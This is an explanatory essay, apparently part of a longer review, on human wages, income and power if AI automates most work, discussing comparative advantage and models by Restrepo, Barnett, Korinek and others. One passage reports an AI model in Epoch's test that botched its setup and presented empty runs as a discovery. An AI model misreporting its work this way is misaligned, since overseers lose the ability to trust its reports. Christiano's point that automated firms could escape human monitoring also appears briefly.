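# Human survival and income in a world where AI does the work and makes the decisions

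## The scenario, and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do nearly all valuable work and make most consequential decisions. Most people now live on their own or a relative's wages, and in such a world many of them might be unable to earn enough to stay alive. The idea is about as old as AI research. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that AI would soon replace all human labour. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of economic models, opens with his forecast. It did not happen soon, and economists and AI researchers still disagree about whether it ever will and what would happen to people if it did.

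Suppose a country is well into this future. A firm that makes kitchens uses AI systems to design them, answer customers and keep the accounts, and robots to cut the wood and fit the cupboards. The owners let an AI system choose where to build the next factory because its choices have made more money than those of the managers it replaced. Another system decides who gets a bank loan. At the ministry, a third drafts the budget and rules on benefit claims, and an official signs the results. She still has her title, but she has handed the decisions to a system whose reasons she may be unable to check. In this debate, "delegation" means handing over decisions in this way.

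In this scenario, a forty-year-old kitchen fitter with no savings is looking for work. Robots can fit kitchens, and do every other trade she could learn, for less than the price of her groceries. The shops are full, perhaps fuller than ever, but she cannot buy anything because she has only her labour to sell, and nobody gains by hiring her at a wage she could live on.

AI could take over work and decisions separately. Machines could do all the work while people still decided what to build and whom to tax, or AI systems could run firms and ministries while people still laid bricks.

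### Earnings, income and power

Whether the fitter goes hungry depends on more than her wage. People who argue about this future often confuse what a person can earn, her income from all sources, and her power to keep that income. A household's monthly budget, in dollars, shows how the three differ.

| | Wage | Return on savings | Public payment | Total income | Cost of necessities | A vote that counts |
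|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,500 | 300 | 700 | 2,500 | 2,000 | Yes |
| The wage goes and the payment rises | 0 | 300 | 2,200 | 2,500 | 2,000 | Yes |
| The government cuts the payment | 1,500 | 300 | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Necessities become dearer | 1,500 | 300 | 700 | 2,500 | 2,600 | Yes |
| Free elections end | 1,500 | 300 | 700 | 2,500 | 2,000 | No |

The $2,000 is this household's subsistence income, which is just enough to buy the food, shelter and other things its members need to stay alive. If the household loses its wage and the government makes up the difference, its income stays the same even though it no longer earns anything. If instead the wage stays the same and the government cuts its payment, the household falls below subsistence. Higher rents and food prices have the same effect even when the household's income doesn't change, so a forecast of wages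 in dollars means little without a forecast of what those dollars will buy.

The end of free elections does not by itself change the household's income, so the household eats as well as before for as long as the government keeps paying. It notices the loss when somebody proposes to cut the $700 and it has no way to stop them.

A vote is only one kind of power, though. People who work can also strike, and they pay taxes that the government wants. Both give them leverage, which is the ability to withhold something from the other side, or otherwise make it worse off, if the two fail to agree. A household that lives on the $2,200 payment has the same income as at the start, but it has no work to withhold, so losing its earnings may still weaken its power.

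### What sets a wage

A firm hires another worker if that worker adds more to its revenue than to its costs. Suppose a bakery with four bakers makes 400 loaves a day, and a fifth would bring it to 460. The 60 extra loaves are the fifth baker's marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work. If each loaf brings in $2 after ingredients, the fifth baker adds $120 a day. The bakery will not pay more than that, and if other bakeries compete for staff, it cannot pay much less. A sixth baker, sharing the same ovens, might add only 40 loaves, worth $80. Once there are enough bakers for each bakery to hire a sixth, $80 becomes the going wage for all of them.

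*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, applies this reasoning to a large influx of AI workers and concludes that each additional one adds less to output and that human wages fall, possibly below subsistence. The argument holds only if the ovens stay scarce. If the bakery can build new ovens as fast as new workers arrive, the sixth baker may add as much as the fifth. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which things an economy can build more of and which, like land, it can't.

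Where a machine does the same job as a person, its price caps the wage more directly. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's announcement of its newest models, gives a price of $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $40 per million it writes. A bookkeeping job that took 500,000 tokens of reading and 50,000 of writing would cost $4 plus $2, or $6. If the model did the job as well as a person, no client would pay a person much more than that, which is about 60 cents an hour for a bookkeeper who needs ten hours.

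But machines also raise the wages of people whose jobs they do not do. A better oven, for example, makes a baker's hour worth more. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents an early model that includes both effects. At first, computers take only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage, and human wages rise with computer productivity. Later, computers do most jobs, and substitution can become the stronger effect, in which case wages fall as fast as computer prices. In this model, wages can rise for a long time before they fall, so past wage growth is weaker evidence than it seems that wages will not fall.

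The $6 for the bookkeeping goes to the people who own the capital used to do it. Capital is the stock of things people own that help to produce other things, such as ovens, buildings and software. The most important capital in this scenario is compute, the computing capacity that AI systems run on, including its chips and energy. Nearly everyone is born with some capacity to work, but only people who inherit capital start life with any. A shift of income from labour to capital is therefore also a shift towards people who already own something.

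Economists track that shift with the labour share, the part of national income paid for work rather than to owners of capital or land. If a country produces 100 and its workers receive 60, the labour share is 60%. Suppose automation triples output to 300 and the labour share halves to 30%. The workers now receive 90, 50% more than before. If the share instead drops to 10%, they receive 30, half their original pay. Wages can therefore rise or fall when the labour share falls, and Trammell and Korinek treat growth in output, growth in wages and the labour share as three separate outcomes.

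*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) finds that, in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles the output, wages are highest at one particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. While the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises the average wage. The paper estimates that further automation would still have this effect. It also says that inequality may grow and that wages in some sectors may fall, so the kitchen fitter's wage could fall even as the average rises. Once the labour share has fallen to the wage-maximising level, more automation with the same capital per worker would not raise the average wage any further.

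### AGI, full automation and control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every kind of work a human can do. Some writers mean only mental work, which excludes much of a kitchen fitter's job, and others include physical work. Many people use the term far more loosely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) counts as AGI any AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and cites work that places today's models in that class. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that "Greg says AGI is here", referring to the company's co-founder Greg Brockman. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI at work, preferred to call Anthropic's Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". None of these people thinks that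 human labour has already lost its value, so we can infer very little about wages from an announcement that AGI has arrived.

Full automation means that machines can do all valuable work without human help, whether or not people still do some of it. One AGI system in one laboratory would not be enough, because full automation also requires enough chips, robots and energy to do all that work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* distinguishes three stages on the way: AI as a tool that people use, machines that do some essential tasks unaided, and machines that do all of them. It predicts that the labour share will fall steeply only after machines can do everything better than people, as AI keeps improving and gets cheaper to run. As long as even a few essential tasks still need people, those who can do them have scarce labour to sell.

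Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals match those of the people concerned, and it depends greatly on which people are meant. An AI system that manages a property fund may have exactly the same goals as the fund's owners, which makes it aligned with its operator, and still raise the rents of ten thousand tenants until they leave. An AI system is controllable if it reliably does what its operator tells it and the operator can correct it or switch it off. The property fund's system could also be controllable and still drive the tenants out.

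### Christiano's three predictions

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out much of the present debate in a short blog post, *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). He gave human-level AI a better than one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime and named the three effects he thought mattered most.

Christiano expected growth to be at least ten times faster, so that four years might bring more change than the previous two hundred. One reason is that robots can build robots far faster than people can raise children, so an economy that runs on machine labour doesn't have to wait for its population to grow. Research would also speed up. If a year of effort halves the cost of computing, AI researchers running on the cheaper computers might need six months for the next halving and three for the one after. Christiano didn't believe it would go so neatly, and he expected diminishing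 returns eventually, but only far beyond human level. He also pointed out that the time the economy took to double had fallen from more than 1,500 years around ten thousand years ago to about 150 in the seventeenth century and about 15 in the twentieth. He admitted that the decades just before he wrote had broken that trend.

He predicted that human wages would fall "probably very far". He thought this was his most robust claim, because he expected machines to eventually do everything people do, equally well. He compared workers to horses, which were useful alongside carriages until engines replaced them altogether. Most people would not work, and those who did would mainly serve other people who wanted a human for the job. Wages would start to fall, unevenly, long before everyone became unemployable.

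Christiano also predicted that human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future. He argued that, at present, almost nothing except human wishes steers the world towards a goal. A company such as PepsiCo pursues profit, but it is made up of people and answers to them. An automated company could keep pursuing profit even if no human cared about the result, and people could hardly monitor trillions of AI workers closely.

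He judged the first two effects fairly likely and, together, good for people. He called the last more speculative, probably bad, easier to prevent by coordination, and more important in the long run. He is optimistic about falling wages because, in the good case, people get their income mainly from owning some of the machines. The post does not explain how someone who owns no machines, such as the kitchen fitter, would get a share in them.

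### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now do a good deal of office and technical work on their own, but not yet reliably enough to replace most of the people who do it. The clearest record of their progress comes from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, such as redrawing a client's engagement ring with a different stone. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the score as the share of projects in which evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The best system scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that figure and warns that it is not a percentage of jobs. Anthropic's engineers have used the same model for software migrations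 that would otherwise have been infeasible, and it has solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Yet *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models available in October met only 65% of the standard that the research group Epoch AI, where the three work, sets for its own staff. The models did well at coding and data analysis but badly at tasks that called for judgment. One of them gave the systems it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs came back empty, and it then presented the empty runs as a discovery. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard. There is less evidence about physical work. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a pair of robot arms, but only in simulation.

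The scenario has not arrived. People still do most of the world's work, and American labour market data looked stronger in October 2026 than two or three months earlier, according to *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (10/22)* (Berger, 2026). But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is reason enough to work out what would follow if the scenario did arrive.

### Where the views part

Some economists expect people to keep earning a living even if machines are better at everything. Others think wages can fall below the cost of staying alive. A third group accepts that wages may disappear and would replace them with income from ownership or from the state. Those who are pessimistic about politics reply that people nobody needs will lose the power to keep such an income. Some also hope that trade and law would protect people from more capable AI, as they now sometimes protect the weak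 from the strong.

Whether people survive and have an income in this scenario depends mostly on three disputed questions. The first is what happens to wages and the price of necessities as machines take over more of the work. The second is whether governments support people whose work they do not need. The third is whether AI that obeys its operators is enough to keep humanity safe.

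## The view that people will still earn a living

Most workers have jobs even though somebody better could replace them. Some economists expect this to remain true when the better worker is a machine. Their main reason is comparative advantage, an idea that David Ricardo used in the early nineteenth century to explain why countries trade. Others expect customers to keep paying for work done by people, or expect firms and governments to change so slowly that most people will stay in work for a long time. But a job only shows that somebody gains by hiring the worker, and the wage may still be too low to live on.

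### Comparative advantage in numbers

A person has a comparative advantage in making a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would, even if they are worse at making everything. For example, a fitter who is worse than a robot at two jobs still has a comparative advantage in one of them if the fitter gives up less of the other job to do it than the robot would.

| | Solar panels built in a day | Or cupboards fitted in a day | Panels given up per cupboard |
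|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Fitter | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The robot's owner wants two cupboards. He can take the robot off panels for a third of a day and lose four panels, or he can give the fitter two panels to do the work. If he hires her, he is two panels better off, and she gets two panels for her day instead of the one she could have built. She has a job because any price between half a panel and two panels per cupboard benefits them both.

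Her wage depends on how scarce the robots are. Suppose people want so many cupboards that robots fit some of them too. A cupboard then sells for two panels, the cost of having a robot fit it, and the fitter earns four panels a day. That is a third of what a robot earns, because her day's work would take a robot a third of a day. She earns $100 a day if a robot rents for $300, but only $10 if robots become plentiful and the rent drops to $30. She still has a comparative advantage in cupboards, but she can't live on $10 a day unless groceries have become cheaper too. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* also objects that the principle implies some human labour stays valuable, but implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

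### Smith's argument from scarce compute

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks it may well stay scarce enough for people to keep earning a living. He compares the situation to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, so that he can spend his time on deals. AI's capacity is limited too, because the world has only so much compute.

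Suppose a block of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer in the same time. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Using the compute for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though an appointment with the AI would be worth five times as much.

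Many technologists told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap compute would get. He replied that his argument holds however much compute there is. In his view, more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising. He argues that if income per head reached $10 million, rich people would happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

This reply is weaker than the rest of his argument, because adding compute to its best uses can become less valuable as those uses grow. If there were already so much AI engineering that another block of compute added only $100 of value there, an AI appointment would cost about $100 and be worth $1,000. No patient would then choose a human appointment worth $200, even if it were free. Smith's reply depends on demand for AI's best work keeping pace with the supply of compute, and he gives no strong reason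 why it must. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to his essay, objects more broadly that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in situations far from those it was made for.

Smith also grants an exception. People don't need compute, but both they and AI need energy. If owners could turn more energy directly into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. In that case, he writes, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but that did not save them once the city land and human care they needed could be used more profitably for motor vehicles. Smith also mentions the cash crops that may have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s, when millions died.

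Smith doubts that this would happen. Chip factories have become far more expensive while energy prices have hardly changed, which suggests to him that something other than energy limits the supply of compute. He also expects most governments to intervene before people starve. In the 2026 repost of the essay, he stresses that he had described a possibility, not a certainty, and calls for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. On his argument, people would still have jobs, and perhaps very good wages, as long as AI is limited by something that does not also limit people. If energy is the only limit, a living wage may depend on the government.

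### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, asks what happens to wages if AGI arrives and compute keeps growing without limit. By AGI, he means that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work. He includes physical work, counting the energy it needs as part of compute, and therapy, because he thinks a machine with enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

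In the model, people's work and machines' work add up. If machines need 50 units of compute to fit a kitchen, they can fit two with 100 units. If people fit another three, the total is five.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. As an economy keeps growing, either the amount of bottleneck work must keep increasing or the value of an extra unit of it rises without limit. His possible examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without its price rising forever. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

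Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose machines did all the research and people did all the farming. Compute grows but the number of people does not, so the economy gets more and more research and no more food. An extra day of farm work becomes more valuable, until it is worth more than the compute needed to do it. Somebody then uses machines to farm. People may go on farming too, but the economy no longer depends on them to produce more food. The value of supplementary work may never rise enough to justify using machines for all of it, so some of it may be done only by people.

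Restrepo argues that Ricardo's principle does not require both people and machines to specialise. A country much larger than its trading partner makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the robots did once they fitted some of the cupboards.

#### From multiplying to adding

Before AGI, workers and machines make each other more productive. Suppose output is the square root of the product of labour and compute. With 100 units of each, output is 100. If compute rises to 400, output doubles to 200 and wages also double.

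After machines have taken on all bottleneck work, a worker is useful because she frees compute for something else. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo shows that output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Y is output, Q is the total amount of compute, H is the compute it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Let A be 1, Q be 1,000 and H be 100, so that output is 1,100. If Q quadruples to 4,000, output rises to 4,100, but people still add only 100.

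If a fitter's daily work would otherwise take 50 units of compute, hiring her frees those units to produce 50 × A elsewhere. No firm will pay her more than that, because it could use compute instead, and competition between firms stops them from paying her much less. Each worker earns the most in the job where replacing her would take the most compute. People in supplementary jobs that firms haven't automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, since at a higher wage firms would automate those jobs too.

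#### Higher average wages, and a labour share near zero

Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked the old way, they would produce as much there as they did before. But a competitive economy already maximises output, so their move cannot increase the total. The output lost elsewhere when they leave, which equals their wages, must therefore be at least as large as what they produce in the zone. The same holds for any representative group, so the average wage cannot be lower than it was before AGI.

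Of these arguments, this one comes closest to a living wage, but it has three limits. First, it concerns the average wage. If fitters go from $100 a day to $40 and an equal number of nurses go from $100 to $200, the average rises, but the fitters may go hungry. Second, the starting point is an economy with no compute at all, not today's economy. Third, the proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land, the workers in the zone have to compete for it with the AGI economy, and total wages can fall. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but the fitters own no land.

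Meanwhile, the labour share goes to zero. It cannot exceed the share of human work in all computing resources, which is H / (Q + H) in the notation above. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for one human brain. For 8 billion people at the lower figure, H is 8 × 10²⁵. If total compute reached 10²⁸, the labour share could be at most about 0.8%. At the higher figure, the limit would be about 44%, so the result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate. But compute keeps growing in the model, and at the long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴ that Restrepo cites, the limit is practically zero with either figure. At today's level, which he estimates at about 10²¹ operations per second, the limit is nearly 100%, so it does not usefully constrain the labour share.

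Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, but in Restrepo's paper it is the upper estimate for a single brain. The headline is also too strong, because Restrepo only raises the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is supplementary and may never be automated.

The average wage can rise even as the labour share becomes tiny, because output grows so much. But neither figure shows how many people have jobs. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a different model, in which a job disappears only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do a random 99% of tasks, the probability that they can do all five core tasks of a job is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so only about one such job in twenty would still need a person. In that model the labour share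 falls because human jobs become rare, and good wages for the few people who still have jobs would not support the rest.

During the transition, the fitter's wage also depends on what holds automation back. If it is a shortage of compute, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually and total wages to rise along the way. If it is missing software, each advance can suddenly automate a kind of work. Fitters may earn a large premium while machines can do everything except fit kitchens. Once machines can do that too, the premium disappears and her wage drops at once to the value of the compute her work saves.

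*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to physical tasks that take far more compute than mental ones. People easily see, move and handle objects, but computers often need enormous resources to do the same. If physical tasks require enough compute, people could keep some physical bottleneck work for a long time, and keep it forever if compute stops growing. Labour would then keep a positive share of income even in a growing economy.

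#### The published discussion

Three MIT researchers, one of whom also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reply to Restrepo's chapter in the same volume. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise the model but find his conclusion about workers "much less assured".

Their main objection is that he compares full automation with none, whereas the world is already partly automated. Going from today's level to full automation could hurt workers even if going from none to full would not. They cite research showing that wages fell when automation mostly took over workers' most expert tasks. Evidence on average wages points the other way. *Resolving the automation paradox* attributes 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. Both findings can be true, since wages can fall in one occupation while the average wage rises.

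Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's assumption that firms would pay workers what they add to output. The owners of AI might become powerful enough to change how income is divided, and people might then need public payments to live on. Scarce materials such as rare earth minerals might limit growth however much compute there is. People also buy different things as they get richer, whereas Restrepo assumes in his production function that demand keeps the same proportions.

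Some of their criticisms suggest that full automation is less likely, or will at least come later. They doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, because improvements in chips have slowed. They also cite a study of computer vision, which estimates that people will remain cheaper than machines for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halves every year. But they also show that growth without human labour does not require machines to do everything. An economy could keep growing through the tasks machines can do, even if people still wanted human athletes.

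### Demand for human service

People may also keep paid work, as athletes do, because some customers want the person as well as the product, and a better machine doesn't give them that. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls the part of the economy that meets this demand the relational sector. It includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers and hospitality workers.

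Imas starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food got cheaper, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. He cites research in which rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between industries, and changes in relative prices account for less. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, he expects people to spend more of their income on services provided by other people, and workers to move into those jobs.

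Imas also ran an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. They varied how much AI had contributed and whether there were many copies or only one. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made art but only 21% to that of AI-made art. This is good evidence of a taste for human work, but uniqueness is much of the appeal of art, and a patient who wants the right diagnosis may not care who makes it. Imas notes that relational industries employ nearly 50 million people in the US, but that figure includes workers whom customers would happily replace with a machine.

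Philip Trammell shows how strong the effect could be with a simple model in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). People get satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and from human service, L:

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

In a model where machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human service only 1, people care far more about machine goods. But each extra machine good adds less satisfaction than the last, and prices depend on the value of one more unit, so machine goods become nearly free as they become abundant. With one unit of human service, the share of spending that goes to people is 12% when there are two units of machine goods, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten.

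Trammell doesn't think most spending will shift to services performed by people. Inventors keep creating new products, so people don't run out of uses for machines. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that, once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, most spending would go to singers. A thousand years later, singing is still a tiny share of the economy. Human services also take up the customer's time, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might skip even a free concert. Other scarce things, such as natural beaches, would compete for the same money.

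In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell adds that the rich have spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages, yet performers are still not a large part of the economy despite enormous growth since then. This is a serious problem for any forecast based on how rich people spend today. Imas says that the labour share may well fall, and claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of rich economies. He is more worried about poorer countries that depend on making goods for export.

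His argument makes it likely that some people will have jobs, but those jobs will pay a living wage only if enough customers have money. If most people have lost their wages and a few owners have all the income, the fitter will be competing with everyone else to serve those owners. She would need to have a skill they want and be paid enough for it to cover her rent.

### Slow organisations

AI might also take much longer to transform the economy than its abilities suggest. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and those with easily checked results, where AI has improved rapidly.

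The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan said that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically, and he limits his forecast to a world without a sharp break, such as one caused by self-improving AI.

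There are signs of this delay inside companies. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) hears from executives that teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while their companies as a whole struggle to benefit. But the delay may not protect jobs for long. If three people can do the work of a department, they can leave and start a competitor with no old departments to reorganise, which could put the slower company out of business.

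*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the pace of change matters. In the modest scenario, AI raises US unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

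Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that wages will hold up, and a delay would not determine where wages end up. The work that people keep in the meantime may not last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to retreat into physical work and work whose results are hard to measure. It calls even this advantage precarious because AI is also getting better at measuring.

In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg agree that organisations matter, but expect a large change once AI agents learn to work well together. In a related model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a worker with the same abilities as AI is worth exactly the cost of one machine. People who are good at coordinating can earn more, because they make a whole team of machines more productive. Yet in the example the paper plots, wages fall for both coordinators and other workers as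 AI improves, even though the coordinators keep their jobs. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, so a low unemployment rate would be poor evidence that people can still live on what they earn.

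## The view that wages can fall below the cost of staying alive

Matthew Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, that AGI may leave most people unable to earn enough to live on, even though he accepts that comparative advantage would still give them something to do. For example, a kitchen fitter who needs $30 a day for food and rent could not live on a job that pays $10. Barnett defines AGI as technology that can replace people at every task, including physical work and any new tasks that appear later, so workers could not move into new occupations as they did after earlier waves of automation.

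Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100. He allows for laws that protect jobs, customers who prefer to hire people, and early distrust of AI managers, but he doesn't calculate the odds from a model. He says he is not predicting starvation, since people could live on other income.

### From more workers to lower wages

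Barnett argues that because AGI is software, its owners can add workers as fast as factories can make the hardware. If those workers can do everything people do, they lower wages just as a huge increase in the human workforce would, because each extra worker adds less when the number of ovens, roads and factories stays the same.

These other kinds of capital may lag behind. The world's stock of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the US railway network would take a lot of planning and slow permitting. But AGI could help build railways too, so the lag might be temporary. To work out what happens after capital catches up, Barnett considers returns to scale, which describe how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion.

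An exact copy of the Earth, with all its workers, machines and land, would double total output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. But investment can add workers and machines, not land, which production also needs. Economists call land a fixed factor for this reason. If the number of workers and machines doubles while land stays the same, output less than doubles, so labour and capital together have decreasing returns.

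Barnett uses a standard formula for output, which with illustrative exponents is

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (people and AGI together), K is capital and W is land. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = 0.6 × A × K^0.3 × W^0.1 / L^0.4

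Suppose AGI increases the labour supply a thousandfold and the fitter earned $100 a day beforehand.

| Increase in labour | Increase in capital | Her daily wage if technology stays the same | Rise in A needed to restore $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | $50 | 2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times | $13 | 8 times |
| 1,000 times | None | $6 | 16 times |

In the first row, only land holds the wage back. She loses half her pay even though the economy produces 500 times as much as before. In the other rows, the shortage of capital also lowers her wage, so technology has to improve much more to make up for it. If A grew by 2% a year, it would take 35 years to double and about 105 years to rise eightfold. At 10% a year, it would take about 7 and 22 years.

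Barnett thinks technological progress may well keep wages from falling for a time. After the Industrial Revolution, innovation outpaced population growth, and wages rose far above subsistence. AGI researchers could speed up innovation again, and he finds it plausible that wages would keep rising for many years after firms everywhere had adopted AGI.

He doesn't expect this to last, because technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AGI and capital to the same land pushes wages down with nothing to offset it.

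This is a good argument that innovation must slow eventually, but it gives almost no indication of when. A century of growth at 1% multiplies productivity by only 2.7, which is nowhere near a physical limit. For fixed factors to outweigh innovation within Barnett's 100 years, AGI would have to use up most of the possible improvements very quickly, or the number of AGI workers would have to grow too fast for even rapid innovation to keep up.

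### Why hunger would no longer put a floor under wages

For most of history, hunger stopped wages from staying below subsistence. As populations grew, more people had to share the same farmland, and each extra worker added less to the harvest. Wages fell until families could barely feed themselves. If they fell further, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. Economists call such an economy Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who described the process in 1798.

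That recovery depends on workers being people. Suppose a person needs $30 a day to live, while a machine that does the same work costs $10 a day, including its energy and the cost of building it. At a wage of $20 a day, people go hungry, but each added machine still earns its owner a profit of $10 a day. Owners keep adding machines until the wage is close to $10. If people die or give up work, more machines replace them, so the wage doesn't return to $30.

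Barnett expects machines to have lower costs than people. People get tired, forget things and lose concentration because they did not evolve to maximize productivity in a modern economy. An AGI without these weaknesses would get more done with the same energy, even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain.

The fitter also needs land for her food and her home, and AGI can use the same land for computers. In the example above, a day's wage buys only a thousandth as much land as before, and better technology doesn't change this because it raises wages and land rents by the same proportion. Technology can help her only by getting more food and housing out of each acre. So even if wages recover in terms of goods in general, she might still be unable to pay her rent.

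### A race between automation and capital

Barnett's example treats an AGI worker as an extra person from the start. In practice, machines take over some tasks long before others. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the University of Virginia economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, models what happens to wages along the way. It breaks work down into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, which Korinek and Suh suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet takes far less compute than walking over uneven ground. In the model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, which rises as technology improves, and only people can do the rest.

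Suppose there are 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines, and a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do. All the tasks are needed, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The following figures come from applying Korinek and Suh's equations to this case, with the same degree of substitution between tasks as in their simulations. Output and wages both start at 1.

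| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 90 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Automation helps workers at first, because machines are plentiful and people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. When machines can do 70 tasks, each of those tasks has about 14 machines and each of the others has only 3 workers, so an extra worker is very valuable. But when machines can do 90 tasks, all 100 workers share the last 10. Each automated task then has about 11 machines and each remaining task has 10 workers, so labour is hardly scarcer than machinery. The wage has fallen by three-quarters from its peak, although people still do a tenth of the tasks. Once machines can do more than 91 tasks, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

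More capital can reverse this fall as long as some tasks remain for people. With 90 tasks automated, increasing the number of machines from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise the wage from 1.2 to about 30. Automation encourages investment in machines by raising their return. But once machines can do all 100 tasks, the wage drops to 1 however many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, wages can rise forever as long as automation is slow enough. With the paper's parameter values, that means the share of tasks left to people must shrink by less than 18% a year. In a simulation where it shrinks by 1% a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising. In another, machines can do every task after 20 years, and wages rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up.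 If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.

The paper also simulates a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first, but capital catches up and wages start growing again around the ninth year. That may be too late for a worker with no savings, who has to buy food in the meantime.

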